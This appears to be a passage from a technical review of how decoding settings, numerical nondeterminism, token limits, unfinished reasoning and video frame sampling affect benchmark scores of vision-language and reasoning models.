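The replies can also help explain a low score, such as the near-chance results that Malagurski Törtei and colleagues got from open models with thinking off. If those models wrote out sensible reasoning and still scored at chance, poor perception is a more likely cause than a failure to find the rule.

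Counting the replies longer than 16 tokens is an easy first check for reasoning that doesn't require the correct answers. In the text studies, it worked well for maths, where at most 1% of the shorter answers contained a reasoning step. It worked badly on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, because many of the answers are long names. Visual tasks that ask for a description or the coordinates of a box would have the same problem, so an evaluator would have to read a sample of the replies.

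## What does greedy decoding do to a score, and what happens to answers that never finish?

Greedy decoding usually helps a little when the model answers with one letter, which takes a single choice of token. A long chain of reasoning takes thousands of choices, each of which affects the ones after it, so greedy decoding can trap the model in a loop that never reaches an answer.

### How temperature changes the choice of token

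If s_i is the model's raw score for token i, then at temperature τ

probability of token i = e^(s_i/τ) / (sum of e^(s_j/τ) over all tokens j)

Suppose that the options A, B and C have raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and that every other token is too unlikely to matter. The probabilities at different temperatures are then:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
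| 0.6 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest raw score.

Most sampling settings also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, A and B together have a probability of 92%, so a top-p of 0.8 discards C and raises the probability of A from 57% to 62%. Two evaluators who both report a temperature of 1 may therefore sample quite differently.

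### When the answer is a single letter

Jahagirdar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different temperatures, using four frames per video and keeping the other settings fixed. Accuracy on Video-MME fell from 50.0% at temperature 0 to 47.1% at 0.7 and 44.9% at 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also lowered scores by 2.3 points on MVBench and 3.1 on LongVideoBench. Scores on TempCompass and the researchers' own benchmark, Meta-Video, rose slightly, but by less than the variation between repeated runs.

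The weights are the same at every temperature, so the model didn't know any less about the videos at temperature 1. It just picked its favourite answer less often. Imagine 100 questions on which the model's first, second and third choices have the probabilities 57%, 35% and 8%. The correct answer is its first choice on 50 questions, its second on 30 and its third on 20. Greedy decoding scores 50%. Sampling at temperature 1 has an expected score of

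50 × 0.57 + 30 × 0.35 + 20 × 0.08 ≈ 41%

In this example, greedy decoding scores higher as long as the model's first choice is right more often than its second or third. If its ranking is no better than chance, each choice is right a third of the time and both methods score 33%. That may be why temperature made no clear difference on Meta-Video, where the model scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and random guessing scores about 20%. It can't explain the result on TempCompass, where the model scored 64.4%, but repeated runs there varied by about three points, enough to hide a loss of the size seen on the other benchmarks.

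### Why temperature 0 doesn't always give the same reply

Evaluators also like greedy decoding because it involves no random draws, so one run should be enough and anyone who repeats it should get the same replies. However, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still make the replies differ.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change the result. Models usually run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result.

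The order of addition depends partly on the *batch*, the group of requests that the computer processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order according to the shape of the calculation, so a question can get slightly different token scores in a batch than it gets alone. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation can repeat exactly when the batch has the same shape, so the common explanation, that processors finish their parts of the work in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. Online services group requests from many users, so the batch changes with the traffic. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, who consider this the main reason nearly all such services give varying replies.

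These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding picked a different word each time, and the replies diverged from there.

A long reply has many more chances to reach a near-tie than a short one. If rounding changes one token in every 10,000 on average, a one-token answer almost always stays the same, but a 10,000-token reply has a 63% chance of diverging somewhere. Yuan and colleagues ran text models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, about the same as if a coin toss decided whether each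 answer was right. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, it was 1.71 points on AIME 2024 and 0.83 on MATH-500.

The wording of a model's replies can often change with little effect on its score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 256 problems from GSM8K and changed only the component that computes attention. The wording changed in 55% of replies, compared with under 1% when Verma reran the same component. Accuracy was 90.2% with one component and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six questions. Verma also tested *prefix caching*, which saves time by reusing calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. Across three models, switching it on or off changed the wording of 34% to 47% of replies, but average accuracy moved by less than one point. Between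 1% and 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or slightly more went from wrong to right.

Software can change a greedy result through how it handles the prompt, as well as through rounding. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small text models through five software packages. For Llama-3.2-1B, two of the packages differed from the reference by an average of about five points across 14 measures. One of them, LangChain, used exactly the same weights, and the researchers traced its difference to how it handled the prompt. For Gemma-3-1B, the average difference was at most one point.

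Batch size seems to have very little effect on the score of a vision-language model that replies with one letter. Jahagirdar and colleagues tested their model on Video-MME in batches of 1 to 32 questions with the Hugging Face backend, and its score stayed between 50.0% and 50.1%.

An evaluator who needs identical replies can get them by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the SGLang software that gives the same result whatever the batch. It runs about 34% slower on average, versus 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, which reduced the standard deviation on AIME to zero for the 7B reasoning model.

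For anyone with enough computing power, they recommend sampling several times and averaging instead. If single runs have a standard deviation of nine points, the average of 16 independent runs has a standard deviation of just over two. Averaging is the better choice for long reasoning because a greedy run, even if exactly repeatable, follows only one of the many paths the model could have taken, and that path may be an unlucky one. Neither method removes the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems.

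### How greedy decoding causes loops

Looping can lower a score far more than rounding does. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open text-only reasoning models on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a reply as looping if it contained the same 30-unit sequence of text at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

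At low temperature, a 1.5B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its replies, and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in 4%. A model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what the smaller model learned.

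They describe two ways in which such errors can cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student easily learns to restate the fact, but the right step is harder to learn because it depends on the problem, and the student may not be able to tell it apart from four other plausible steps. Training then leads the student to split the 70% evenly among the five steps, at 14% each. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it is now the most probable action, and greedy decoding always picks it. The student then faces almost the same choice and restates the fact again.

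In general, if restating has probability p and the student can't distinguish between n possible steps, greedy decoding chooses to restate whenever

p > (1 − p)/n

With p at 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause a loop. Sampling at temperature 1 breaks the loop, because the student would restate the fact ten times in a row only about six times in a million. But the student still takes the right step only 14% of the time. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. In their tests, raising it removed most loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer replies than their teacher.

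The other kind of loop can happen even when the right step isn't hard to learn. If several steps are about equally good, small errors in training make the model slightly more likely to take one of them, and the same one whenever a similar choice comes up. Greedy decoding then picks that step every time. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because each time a passage appears, the model assigns a higher probability to continuing it the same way.

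Pipis and colleagues demonstrated both mechanisms in small models that they trained on an artificial task of finding paths through a graph, and they acknowledge that real reasoning models are more complicated. In one suggestive test on real models, they cut a reply by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress without getting stuck, so the text up to that point hadn't made a loop inevitable.

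Developers' advice fits these findings. According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, including on the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.6 for its Qwen3 models, on the advice of Qwen's developers. The recommended temperatures for Qwen3.5-2B in thinking mode are at least 0.6. GPTNT also used 0.6, partly to stop its models from getting stuck.

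Greedy decoding in both modes can therefore put thinking mode at a disadvantage, even though the settings are equal. Loops may explain some of the losses from thinking in the coloured-cube experiment, where many of the greedily decoded thoughts ran out of tokens.

### When the token limit cuts the answer off

A model can also fail to answer simply because it runs out of room. Verma ran Qwen3-8B in direct mode on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changed only the token limit:

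| Token limit | Accuracy | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens changes the model's apparent ability at grade-school maths from mediocre to excellent. With thinking on and a limit of 256, every reply ran out of tokens during the reasoning and accuracy was 8.4%, so comparing that figure with the 51.55% from direct mode would show almost nothing about whether thinking helps. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of practice questions until almost every reply finishes and the score stops rising.

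That works when the replies are slightly too long, but some models go on almost indefinitely. Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-2B in thinking mode on the 3,040 problems of MathVision with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Of the reasoning traces, 64.5% finished, 31.8% reached the limit, and 3.7% fell into word-for-word loops. Greedy decoding can't be the cause, because they sampled at a temperature of 1.0. In most of the traces that ran out of tokens, the model was still correcting itself.

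### Should unfinished answers count as wrong?

If every unfinished answer scores zero, then

accuracy = finish rate × accuracy on finished answers

Qwen3.5-2B scored 40.1% overall in thinking mode and 62.2% on the questions where it finished thinking. Dividing the first figure by the second gives its finish rate, 64.5%.

The formula works only if unfinished answers score zero. In Verma's test with a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of replies stopped before the limit, yet 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of the replies must have contained a readable correct answer before the limit cut them off. An evaluator therefore has to count replies without an answer separately from those that reached the limit.

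Qwen3.5-2B scored 44.2% in direct mode. Its thinking score is 4.1 points lower than that if unfinished thoughts count as wrong, but 18.0 points higher, at 62.2%, if the evaluator leaves them out. Some direct replies also failed to finish, and leaving those out would raise the direct score too, but it would reach 62.2% only if about 71% or fewer of the direct replies finished.

Neither figure shows which mode reasons better. In the first, an answer that needed a few more tokens counts as wrong. The second compares the modes on different sets of questions, because models are more likely to finish the easy ones. In Pipis and colleagues' study, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its replies to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of its replies to the easiest.

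A made-up example with totals close to the real ones shows how much this can matter. Take 50 easy and 50 hard problems:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode: finished | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65 |
| Thinking mode: correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Direct mode: correct | 35 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 44 |

Thinking mode gets 40 of its 65 finished problems right, or 62%, and appears to beat direct mode by about 18 points. But 45 of those 65 problems are easy. If direct mode does as well on them as on other problems of the same difficulty, it would score 54% on the same 65, and the real advantage of thinking would be only about 8 points. Evaluators can avoid this bias by comparing the modes on the problems both finished, although the result then applies only to those problems.

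Tan and colleagues found direct evidence that the unfinished problems were harder. When they raised the limit to as much as 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished thoughts reached an answer, but fewer than a quarter of those answers were right. If the unfinished thoughts had been as accurate as the finished ones, about 62% of them would have ended correctly. This low accuracy also weakens their conclusion that thinking fails mainly because it doesn't finish, rather than because the reasoning is flawed. Still, a quarter of the unfinished 35.5% is about 9 points, so a longer limit could raise the thinking score to as much as 49%, above the direct score.

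When very few answers are missing, the way they are counted has little effect on overall accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues left out replies they couldn't parse, which, judging by their totals, were only about 118 of 15,400. Counting them could change overall accuracy by less than one point, though it could change a single model's accuracy more if most of them came from that model.

### Which models fail to finish?

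Tan and colleagues measured finish rates for three sizes each of Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 on MathVision. In the table below, the finish rates for the two 4B models come from dividing the thinking score by the accuracy on finished thoughts. The last column gives the finish rate at which thinking would match direct mode if accuracy on finished thoughts stayed the same.

| Model | Thinking score | Thoughts finished | Accuracy when finished | Direct score | Finish rate needed |
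|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.0% | 46.1% | 30.4% | 15.3% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 40.1% | 64.5% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.3% | 90% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 86% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.2% | 52.4% | 38.5% | 16.6% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 36.5% | 69.0% | 52.9% | 24.2% | 46% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 49.9% | 84% | 59.1% | 33.9% | 57% |

Larger models finish more often in both families, just as larger text models loop less often. Thinking can still be the better mode for a model with a low finish rate. InternVL3.5-2B finishes only slightly more often than Qwen3.5-2B, yet it gains 12 points from thinking because its direct answers are much weaker than Qwen3.5-2B's. The Qwen3.5 models write thousands of tokens even in direct mode, so they have less to gain from a separate thinking step.

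Models also fail to finish more often when more of the problem is in the image. MathVerse, another maths benchmark, presents each problem in several versions that differ in how much of the information is in the diagram rather than the text. Qwen3.5-2B failed to finish 3.9% of its thoughts when all the information was in the text, 7.2% when most of it was in the text, and 13.6% when all of it was in the image. From the text-only to the image-only version, the rate rose from 26.9% to 36.5% for the 0.8B model and from 0.6% to 2.2% for the 4B model.

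In the stalled reasoning that Tan and colleagues read, the model kept returning to unclear details, such as a small right-angle mark or crowded labels, without seeing them any better. An unfinished answer can therefore indicate weak perception, and an evaluator who excludes unfinished answers may be removing the questions on which the model couldn't read the picture.

### What helps

A higher token limit helps only if the model is making progress. Alimaskina and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B at its usual 16-bit precision with a version they had compressed to 2 bits per weight. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the 16-bit model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. The 2-bit model wrote far more, but its accuracy barely changed.

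Another remedy is to stop the thought at a fixed point and make the model answer, as in the omni-modal test described earlier that closed the reasoning after 1,024 tokens. Tan and colleagues compared this approach with several others on MathVision. The table gives accuracy for three Qwen3.5 models, and the average number of tokens that the 2B model used per problem:

| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | Tokens (2B) |
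|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, unfinished counts as wrong | 14.0% | 40.1% | 68.3% | 22,600 |
| Thinking with a forced answer | 22.4% | 46.3% | 70.4% | 20,700 |
| One direct answer | 15.3% | 44.2% | 65.9% | 8,500 |
| One direct answer, loops cut short | 23.1% | 46.4% | 66.7% | 7,300 |
| Majority vote over eight direct answers | 27.7% | 54.5% | 71.3% | 67,800 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 30.7% | 57.3% | 73.7% | 54,000 |

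Forcing an answer adds 6 points for the 2B model. Direct mode also improves when the software detects a loop, cuts the reply where the loop began and lets the model continue briefly. With both repairs, the 2B model scores 46.3% with thinking and 46.4% without. Thinking therefore lowers this model's score by 4 points, raises it by 18 or makes almost no difference, depending on how the evaluator handles unfinished answers. The 4B model still scores almost 4 points higher with thinking after both repairs.

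Tan and colleagues designed a method called YOTO to avoid relying on a thought that has gone wrong. The model first gives up to four direct answers. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the software adds up the estimates for matching answers. If one answer's total reaches 2, the process stops. Otherwise the model starts a single thought, and another probe checks it every 1,024 tokens. If the estimated chance of a correct finish falls below about 12%, the software abandons the thought and asks for up to four more direct answers. If the thought finishes, its answer counts as one vote alongside the direct answers.

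Most of the gain seems to come from having several attempts. A plain vote over eight direct answers lifts the 2B model 14.4 points above its thinking score, and the full method adds only 2.8 more, though it uses fewer tokens. When Tan and colleagues removed the thought from their method, the 2B model still scored 55.4%. The comparison gives the model only one attempt at thinking, so it doesn't measure how well a vote over several thoughts would do. But more computing doesn't explain the whole gain, because the method still scored 53.0% with the 2B model when adjusted to use no more tokens than ordinary thinking.

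The probe that monitors the model's thinking stops few thoughts that would have led to a right answer. Tan and colleagues checked this by letting the abandoned thoughts run on. For the 2B model, 60% would never have finished, 30% would have given a wrong answer and 10% a right one. However, the probes need training on problems with known answers, so the 57.3% describes a model with added software, not the thinking mode that users get.

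Forcing a model to answer at the token limit can also change what an experiment seems to show about training. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a text-only reasoning model, with reinforcement learning and measured gains of 1.0 to 5.5 points. When Fan forced both the original and the trained model to answer at the limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, because the training had mostly taught the model to answer before reaching it.

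Some models find an answer and then fail to stop. Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish these *commitment failures* from *path-finding failures*, in which the model starts looping before it has any answer. Their remedy, loop rescue, detects repetition and then either accepts an answer the model gave earlier or passes the problem to the 16-bit version. On MATH-500, it raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2% to 74.2%. The 74.2% is a combined score for both versions, because the stronger 16-bit version answers the problems passed to it.

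## How much does a video score depend on the frames the model is shown?

Showing a model 128 frames of a video instead of 4 can raise its score by more than 15 points, which is often more than the gap between two competing models. The choice of frames has less effect on the total score, but it can change the answers to a fifth of the questions.

### Rate, cap and phase

*Uniform sampling* takes the same number of evenly spaced frames from every video, whatever its length. Eight frames are 2 seconds apart in a 16-second clip and 75 seconds apart in a ten-minute video. *Fixed-rate sampling* takes a set number of frames per second, so longer videos get more frames. Evaluators usually add a cap, because a long film would otherwise overflow the model's input. At r frames per second, a video of T seconds then gets

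number of frames = min(rT, cap)

When a video exceeds the frame cap, software can either spread the permitted frames evenly over the whole video or keep the original rate and ignore everything after the cap. Jahagirdar and colleagues chose the first, because the second may cut off the part that the question is about. On 100 long videos from Video-MME, spreading the frames gave a score about two points higher, but with so few videos the difference could be due to chance.

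Neither rule specifies the *phase*, or where the first frame falls. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video could be taken at 0, 75, 150 seconds and so on, or at the middle of each 75-second stretch, starting at 37.5 seconds. Both are uniform eight-frame samples, but they have no frames in common.

Suppose that a question depends on an event that lasts d seconds and is equally likely to happen at any point in the video. With N evenly spaced frames,

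chance that at least one frame shows the event = min(1, dN/T)

The table applies this to a 5-second event in a 10-minute video. The last column gives the expected score of an ideal model that always answers correctly when it sees the event and otherwise guesses among four options.

| Frames | Spacing | Chance of seeing the event | Ideal model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 seconds | 7% | 30% |
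| 32 | 19 seconds | 27% | 45% |
| 64 | 9 seconds | 53% | 65% |
| 128 | 5 seconds | 100% | 100% |

With eight frames, the ideal model scores 30%, and 23 of those percentage points come from lucky guesses. Even 128 frames may be too few if the question is about movement. To tell which way a ball is rolling, the model needs at least two frames of it, but 128 frames include two from the same 5-second event only about 7% of the time.

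### Frame budgets and published scores

Jahagirdar and colleagues collected the Video-MME scores that recent papers give for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that they range from 46.6% to 66.1%. These scores differ by up to 19.5 points for the same weights, while the improvements presented in the same papers are typically 2 to 5 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, published scores on LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos, range from 38.7% to 58.0%.

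The researchers changed one setting at a time to find out which ones matter. They used several existing benchmarks and their own, Meta-Video, which has 1,000 questions about 791 videos of up to an hour. They drew these from five benchmarks, after discarding any questions that models could answer from black frames. Testing every frame budget on Meta-Video takes about a fifth of the computing time that the larger benchmarks need.

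The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with uniform sampling were:

| Frames | Video-MME | TempCompass | MVBench | LongVideoBench | Meta-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | 64.4% | 59.2% | 50.3% | 24.8% |
| 8 | 53.3% | 70.3% | 63.4% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 58.0% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 56.1% | 33.4% |
| 32 | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% | 58.7% | 36.1% |
| 64 | 63.5% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 65.5% | 73.4% | 68.0% | 60.2% | 40.8% |

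The 15.5-point rise on Video-MME is large enough to account for most of the range in published scores, but not all of it, because the lowest published score is below even the four-frame result. Some of the papers must have differed in other ways.

More frames helped less on the longest videos. On Meta-Video, going from 4 to 128 frames raised the score by 19.4 points for videos under five minutes and by 9.2 for those over twenty. In a video of twenty minutes to an hour, 128 frames are still 9 to 28 seconds apart, so the model can miss a short event. The same problem may explain why Qwen3-VL-4B scored 12.4 points below its published result on LVBench, where the average video lasts 67 minutes.

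The frame budget can also decide which model wins. These are the average scores of two small models over seven benchmarks:

| Frames | InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3% | 48.7% | +3.6 |
| 8 | 54.0% | 52.2% | +1.8 |
| 16 | 56.8% | 54.8% | +2.0 |
| 32 | 58.6% | 57.6% | +1.0 |
| 64 | 58.8% | 59.1% | −0.3 |
| 128 | 58.4% | 61.1% | −2.7 |

InternVL scores higher than Qwen with few frames but falls behind with many. InternVL is therefore the better choice when a model can be shown only eight frames per video. A test of the best each model can do should use the frame count at which that model scores highest, and Qwen leads on that comparison. On Meta-Video, Qwen overtakes InternVL at a lower frame count, 16, and leads by more than 11 points at 128.

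Fixed-rate sampling gives short clips fewer frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.6% on MVBench with 32 evenly spaced frames but 64.1% at one frame per second with a cap of 32. Raising the cap to 64 made no difference, because a 16-second clip yields only 16 frames at that rate. On Video-MME, where most videos are long enough to reach the cap, the two sampling methods gave almost the same score.

### Decoder, resolution and input form

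Jahagirdar and colleagues compared three video decoders, two of which gave nearly identical results. With the third, torchvision, scores were ten points lower on MVBench, at 49.1%, and seven points lower on TempCompass, but almost unchanged on Video-MME and Meta-Video. The losses were concentrated on benchmarks of short clips, perhaps because an error of a second or so in locating a frame would matter more in a short clip than in a long video. The decoder didn't change the overall ranking of the models.

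Lowering the resolution limit from 602,112 to 200,704 pixels per frame changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score by only about 0.1 points. But this test used only four frames, and an average can hide effects on questions that depend on small print. *Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the same total number of pixels: 32 large frames, 64 medium ones or 128 small ones. The 128 small frames gave the best average on Video-MME's short videos, but each of the other two divisions led to correct answers on some questions that were missed with the small frames.

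Presenting the frames as a video or as separate images had a larger effect, and the format that scored higher changed with the number of frames. Separate images scored 5.0 points higher than video on TempCompass with four frames, but 7.4 points lower on MVBench with 128 frames.

How the frames are passed to the model explains much of a difference in scores between two inference backends. With four frames per video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 24% on Meta-Video with Hugging Face's software and about 30% with vLLM. Guessing scores about 20%, so the model seemed more than twice as far above chance with vLLM. vLLM sent the frames as separate images, which bypassed the model's pooling. Pooling merges neighbouring frames in pairs, so skipping it produced twice as many visual tokens.

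Four frames from a ten-minute video are two and a half minutes apart and may show different scenes, so merging neighbouring frames could easily lose detail. With 128 frames, neighbours are much more alike, so merging them loses less detail while halving a very long input.

When Jahagirdar and colleagues changed the vLLM backend to use the model's own video processing, the model's score fell to between 26% and 27%. This closed between just over half and about three quarters of the gap between the backends, depending on batch size. They attribute the gap to the bypassed pooling, but one to three points remain, so something else probably differs between the backends.

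### A controlled comparison of small models

Developers often test their own models with different sampling rules and then print the scores side by side. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, retested four models with at most 4 billion parameters under one rule: two frames per second, with a minimum of 4 frames and a maximum of 96. They chose that maximum because the smallest model, SmolVLM2, could not take more. These are the MVBench results for the other three:

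| Model | Developer's sampling | Published score | Score under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 16 evenly spaced frames | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2 frames per second, up to 768 | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Ovis2-2B | up to 12 frames | 64.9% | 65.8% |

The three models' published scores spanned five points, with Ovis2 last. Under the common rule, Ovis2 comes first, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the three models perform about equally well.

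Brkic and colleagues suggest that InternVL3 lost five points on MVBench because two frames per second is too sparse for fast actions in short clips. That explanation can apply only to clips under eight seconds, because longer clips get at least as many frames at that rate as the 16 the developer used. The average MVBench clip lasts about 16 seconds and gets about 32 frames. InternVL3 may instead do worse with more frames, as the later InternVL3.5 models did above 32 or 64.

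The common rule had much less effect on the Video-MME score of Qwen2.5-VL, which had already used nearly the same sampling. Its score rose steeply from 16 frames to 256, where it peaked at about 62%, then dropped slightly at 600.

A common cap also favors some models over others. The 96-frame limit suits SmolVLM2 but keeps Qwen2.5-VL well below the number of frames at which it performs best. The cap is still useful for comparing how models perform when they all see the same frames.

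### Stable totals, changing answers

Two evaluators can use the same number of frames and still show the model different moments, because their sampling starts at different points in the video. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*. They gave models eight evenly spaced frames, then shifted all eight by a third or two thirds of the gap between them. They used about 600 questions from three benchmarks. Because the order of the answer options also affects what a model picks, they asked each question with ten different orders and took the most common answer.

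| Model | Answers that differ between two phases | Answers that change across three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7% | 26.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.2% | 22.2% |

Accuracy moved by less than two points in every case. Rerunning the Qwen models without any shift changed only 2% to 4% of their answers, so hardware rounding can't explain the changes.

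The total score stays stable because gains and losses nearly cancel. If 80 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong, 85 from wrong to right, and 35 from one wrong option to another, 20% of the answers have changed but the score has risen by only half a percentage point.

The model was probably uncertain about many of these questions anyway. Zhu and colleagues split the ten option orders into two groups of five and compared the most common answer in each. These answers differed on about 19% of questions when the frames were identical, and on 25% to 28% when the phase also differed. Changing the phase therefore adds 6 to 9 percentage points of disagreement beyond the effect of option order.

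Showing the model more frames makes its answers depend less on the phase, but doesn't remove the effect. On Video-MME, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that differed between two phases fell from 34.7% with four frames to 22.1% with 32.

Evaluators already use different phases without intending to. Zhu and colleagues compared four rules from existing software that all count as uniform sampling. Switching between any two of them changed 12% to 24% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, while the scores stayed within 1.2 points of each other. The largest change, 23.6%, came from switching between the first frame of each segment and the middle one.

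The choice of phase hardly matters for a single overall score. It matters more when two models have close scores. Qwen3-VL's lead over Qwen2.5-VL, for example, was 4.0, 6.1 or 6.7 points depending on the phase. The phase also matters to anyone who uses individual answers, for instance to collect examples of what a model can't do, because almost half of Qwen2.5-VL's answers changed at least once across 13 phases.

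Evaluators can at least state the sampling phase. Some benchmarks do, though Zhu and colleagues knew of none. *HanDyVQA* (2025), which tests understanding of hands handling objects, gives a formula that selects the middle frame of each segment. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data, also specifies midpoints.

Stating the phase makes a result repeatable, but the choice is still arbitrary. Evaluators can instead run the model at several phases and average the probabilities it gives each option. With Qwen3-VL, averaging three runs of eight frames scored 60.4%, about the same as one run with 32 frames. When the researchers shifted all the frames by half a step, 10.1% of the averaged answers changed, compared with 18.2% for a single eight-frame run. The method takes three runs per question and works only if the evaluator can see the option probabilities.

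### When a small frame budget suppresses ability

A small budget suppresses a model's score when the model could have answered from frames that it never received. This is most likely when the evidence is brief. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, wrote 1,000 questions about short events, such as an object falling or a button flashing. In a sample that they timed, 88% of the events lasted no more than a second. They tested four models at several frame rates:

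| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 per second | 16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 27.1% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro scores only slightly higher than Qwen3.5-27B at one frame per second, but 13.5 points higher at five. Part of the 13.5-point gap may arise because models that take a video as a sequence of frames received at most 128 frames.

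The low rate also distorts the main ranking. Seed-2.0-Pro leads with 39.6%, but it used its provider's own video processing, while Gemini-3.1-Pro ran at one frame per second. At five frames per second, Gemini would trail by 1.3 points instead of 12.7.

Raising the frame rate did little for the Qwen models, which could mean that they still lacked the right frames or that they couldn't use them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had two people inspect the frames for 300 questions. At eight frames per second, they judged the frames sufficient for at least 278 of the questions, yet the open models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. The scoring was strict, since a four-option multiple-choice question counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four of the shuffled orders tested. But people scored 84% on the benchmark, so most of these failures reflect the models'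 limited ability to use the frames, and showing them more frames wouldn't fix that.

The effect of a small frame budget also depends on the kind of question. In *DataVista*, going from 8 to 32 frames raised five models' average score by 11.6 points on chart-reading questions, 4.7 on second-level questions and 2.1 on third-level questions, which depend more on the narrative than on any one chart. A chart may be on screen for only a few seconds, so a small sample of frames can miss it more easily than a story that runs through the whole video. The top model also changed with the number of frames, from GPT-5 at 8 and 16 to Gemini-3.1-Pro at 32 and 50.

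Fewer than 64 frames is too few for most current models on longer videos. All 13 open models in *VideoMemBench* (2026), which tests conversations about a video, scored higher with 64 frames than with 16. The strongest, Qwen3-VL-235B, rose further, from 31.7% with 64 frames to 34.4% with 128. In *SENRI* (2026), a benchmark of long real-life videos, four Qwen models scored 3.6 to 9.4 points higher with 512 frames than with 32. Qwen3.5-27B was 5.8 points ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at 32 frames, but the two tied at 512.

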